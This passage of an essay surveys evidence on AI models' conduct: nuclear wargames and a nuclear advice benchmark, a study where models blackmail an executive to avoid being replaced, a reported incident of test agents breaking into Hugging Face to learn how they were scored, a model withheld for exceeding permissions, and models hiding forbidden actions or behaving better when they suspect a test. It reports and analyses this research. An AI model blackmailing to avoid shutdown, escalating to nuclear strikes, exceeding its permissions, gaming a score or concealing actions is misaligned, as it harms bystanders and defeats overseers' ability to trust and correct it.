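The rules also favoured aggression. Each turn, whichever side had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. The models were also given leaders to play, one firm and afraid of looking weak, the other unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Gemini's boasts about its own unpredictability could therefore have been part of the role. Payne answers that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefings, so the briefings can't explain everything. That is fair, but different models could also play the same role very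 differently.

He also had no human players. He compares the models with real leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945, but those leaders knew a strike would destroy real cities. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison, giving both models and national-security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, though the game offered no nuclear options and the models are now old.

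A different method produces much calmer results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to recommend one option from a short list. The models answered each version of each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. This tests judgement more than conduct, because the models advised a government and never saw the consequences.

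In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Each model recommended threatening to use them between 8% and 22% of the time. In scenarios about whether a country should build nuclear weapons, nearly every answer was no.

The set-up probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results. A model answering a single question hasn't spent fifteen turns losing ground, and no rule rewards it for going further than its opponent. If so, a model's restraint depends heavily on the situation, as a person's does. GPT-5.2 is the clearest example. It recommended restraint in most of the benchmark's crises but resorted to nuclear strikes in Payne's when it was running out of time.

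The models' advice in the benchmark was also inconsistent. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the two countries have different strategies and a good adviser might take account of that. They also have no human answers to compare with, and a panel of experts might be just as inconsistent.

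### Knowing it was wrong

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models from several companies in the role of an email assistant that can blackmail the man who plans to replace it. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Some models recognised that they were doing wrong. Grok 3 Beta, for instance, reasoned that blackmail was risky and unethical but might be the most effective way to avoid being shut down, and then sent the threat. This is a clear case of a model judging correctly and acting badly, though its written reasoning may not reflect what made it act. Telling the models in advance not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not end it.

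The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail tempting and left few alternatives, so the 96% rate doesn't show how often an assistant in a real office would blackmail someone. They also didn't test people in the same scenario. Most employees who learn that they are about to lose their job don't blackmail anyone, but few of them have compromising information about their boss.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This difference makes the blackmail more worrying and good results on such tests harder to trust.

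### A break-in and a cancelled release

There is now evidence from a real incident as well as from invented offices. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored.

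This is a clear case of instrumental harm. The agents had no grievance against Hugging Face and, as far as anyone can tell, were not frightened or angry. They acted like a student who breaks into an examiner's house to read the answers. They have a partial excuse, because the test required them to break into computer systems. But a human security tester who attacked an uninvolved company to improve his own score would lose his job and might go to prison, and most testers don't do this.

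In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

Staying within limits isn't the same as being good. A clerk who exceeds his authority to warn the public about a poisoned well has done better than one who follows the rules. Without details of the tests, nobody outside OpenAI can say for what purpose the model was exceeding its authority. Still, it is sensible to insist that a machine stay within limits when its values are uncertain. The decision also shows that the testing worked, since OpenAI found the fault and held the model back.

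### Evidence of improvement

By Anthropic's account, Claude's blackmail rate in tests fell from 96% to zero in a few months, which is probably faster than any human institution has improved its staff's behavior. The company says that the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely blackmails anyone, unlike the early version used in the experiments on emotions. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in the company's tests.

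Developers also publish evidence in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released on essentially every measure. But Anthropic also wrote that the model probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any earlier one, because it was much more capable and people would trust it with more. The card also reports that, in rare cases, earlier versions of the model had done things they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them.

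System cards come from companies with products to sell, though a company that only wanted to look good probably wouldn't have published that last part. A bigger problem is that models may recognize the tests. The blackmail scenario became famous in 2025, and later models may have been trained on accounts of it. If a newer model behaves well partly because it recognizes a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves elsewhere. Researchers are working on this, for instance by weakening the patterns inside a model that are active when it suspects a test, but they can't yet rule out the problem.

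### What finished products reveal about defaults

Every system in these comparisons had been through post-training, so their successes don't show that a machine with wide knowledge is good by default. Claude's record on blackmail improved because Anthropic worked on it. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 showed restraint because its training rewarded it for sounding peaceful, but he points out that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

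The failures don't show that such a machine is bad by default either, because post-training can cause faults as well as fix them. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that the models' excessive caution and habit of saying no probably came from that training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a high score, which may well have something to do with the fact that developers train agents by rewarding them for high scores. Anthropic, however, attributes the blackmail mainly to Claude's pretraining data, which included many stories about evil AIs determined to survive. It thinks its post-training at the time merely failed to correct the problem. Of the three explanations, this one counts most against goodness by default, but it is one company's account of one kind of failure.

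To find out, researchers would have to give a large model the same dilemmas and games before and after it is trained to behave well. Even when they can get access to a model without that training, it is hard to test, because a model that has only learned to continue text may follow a letter to The Ethicist with another person's letter about a different problem instead of giving advice.
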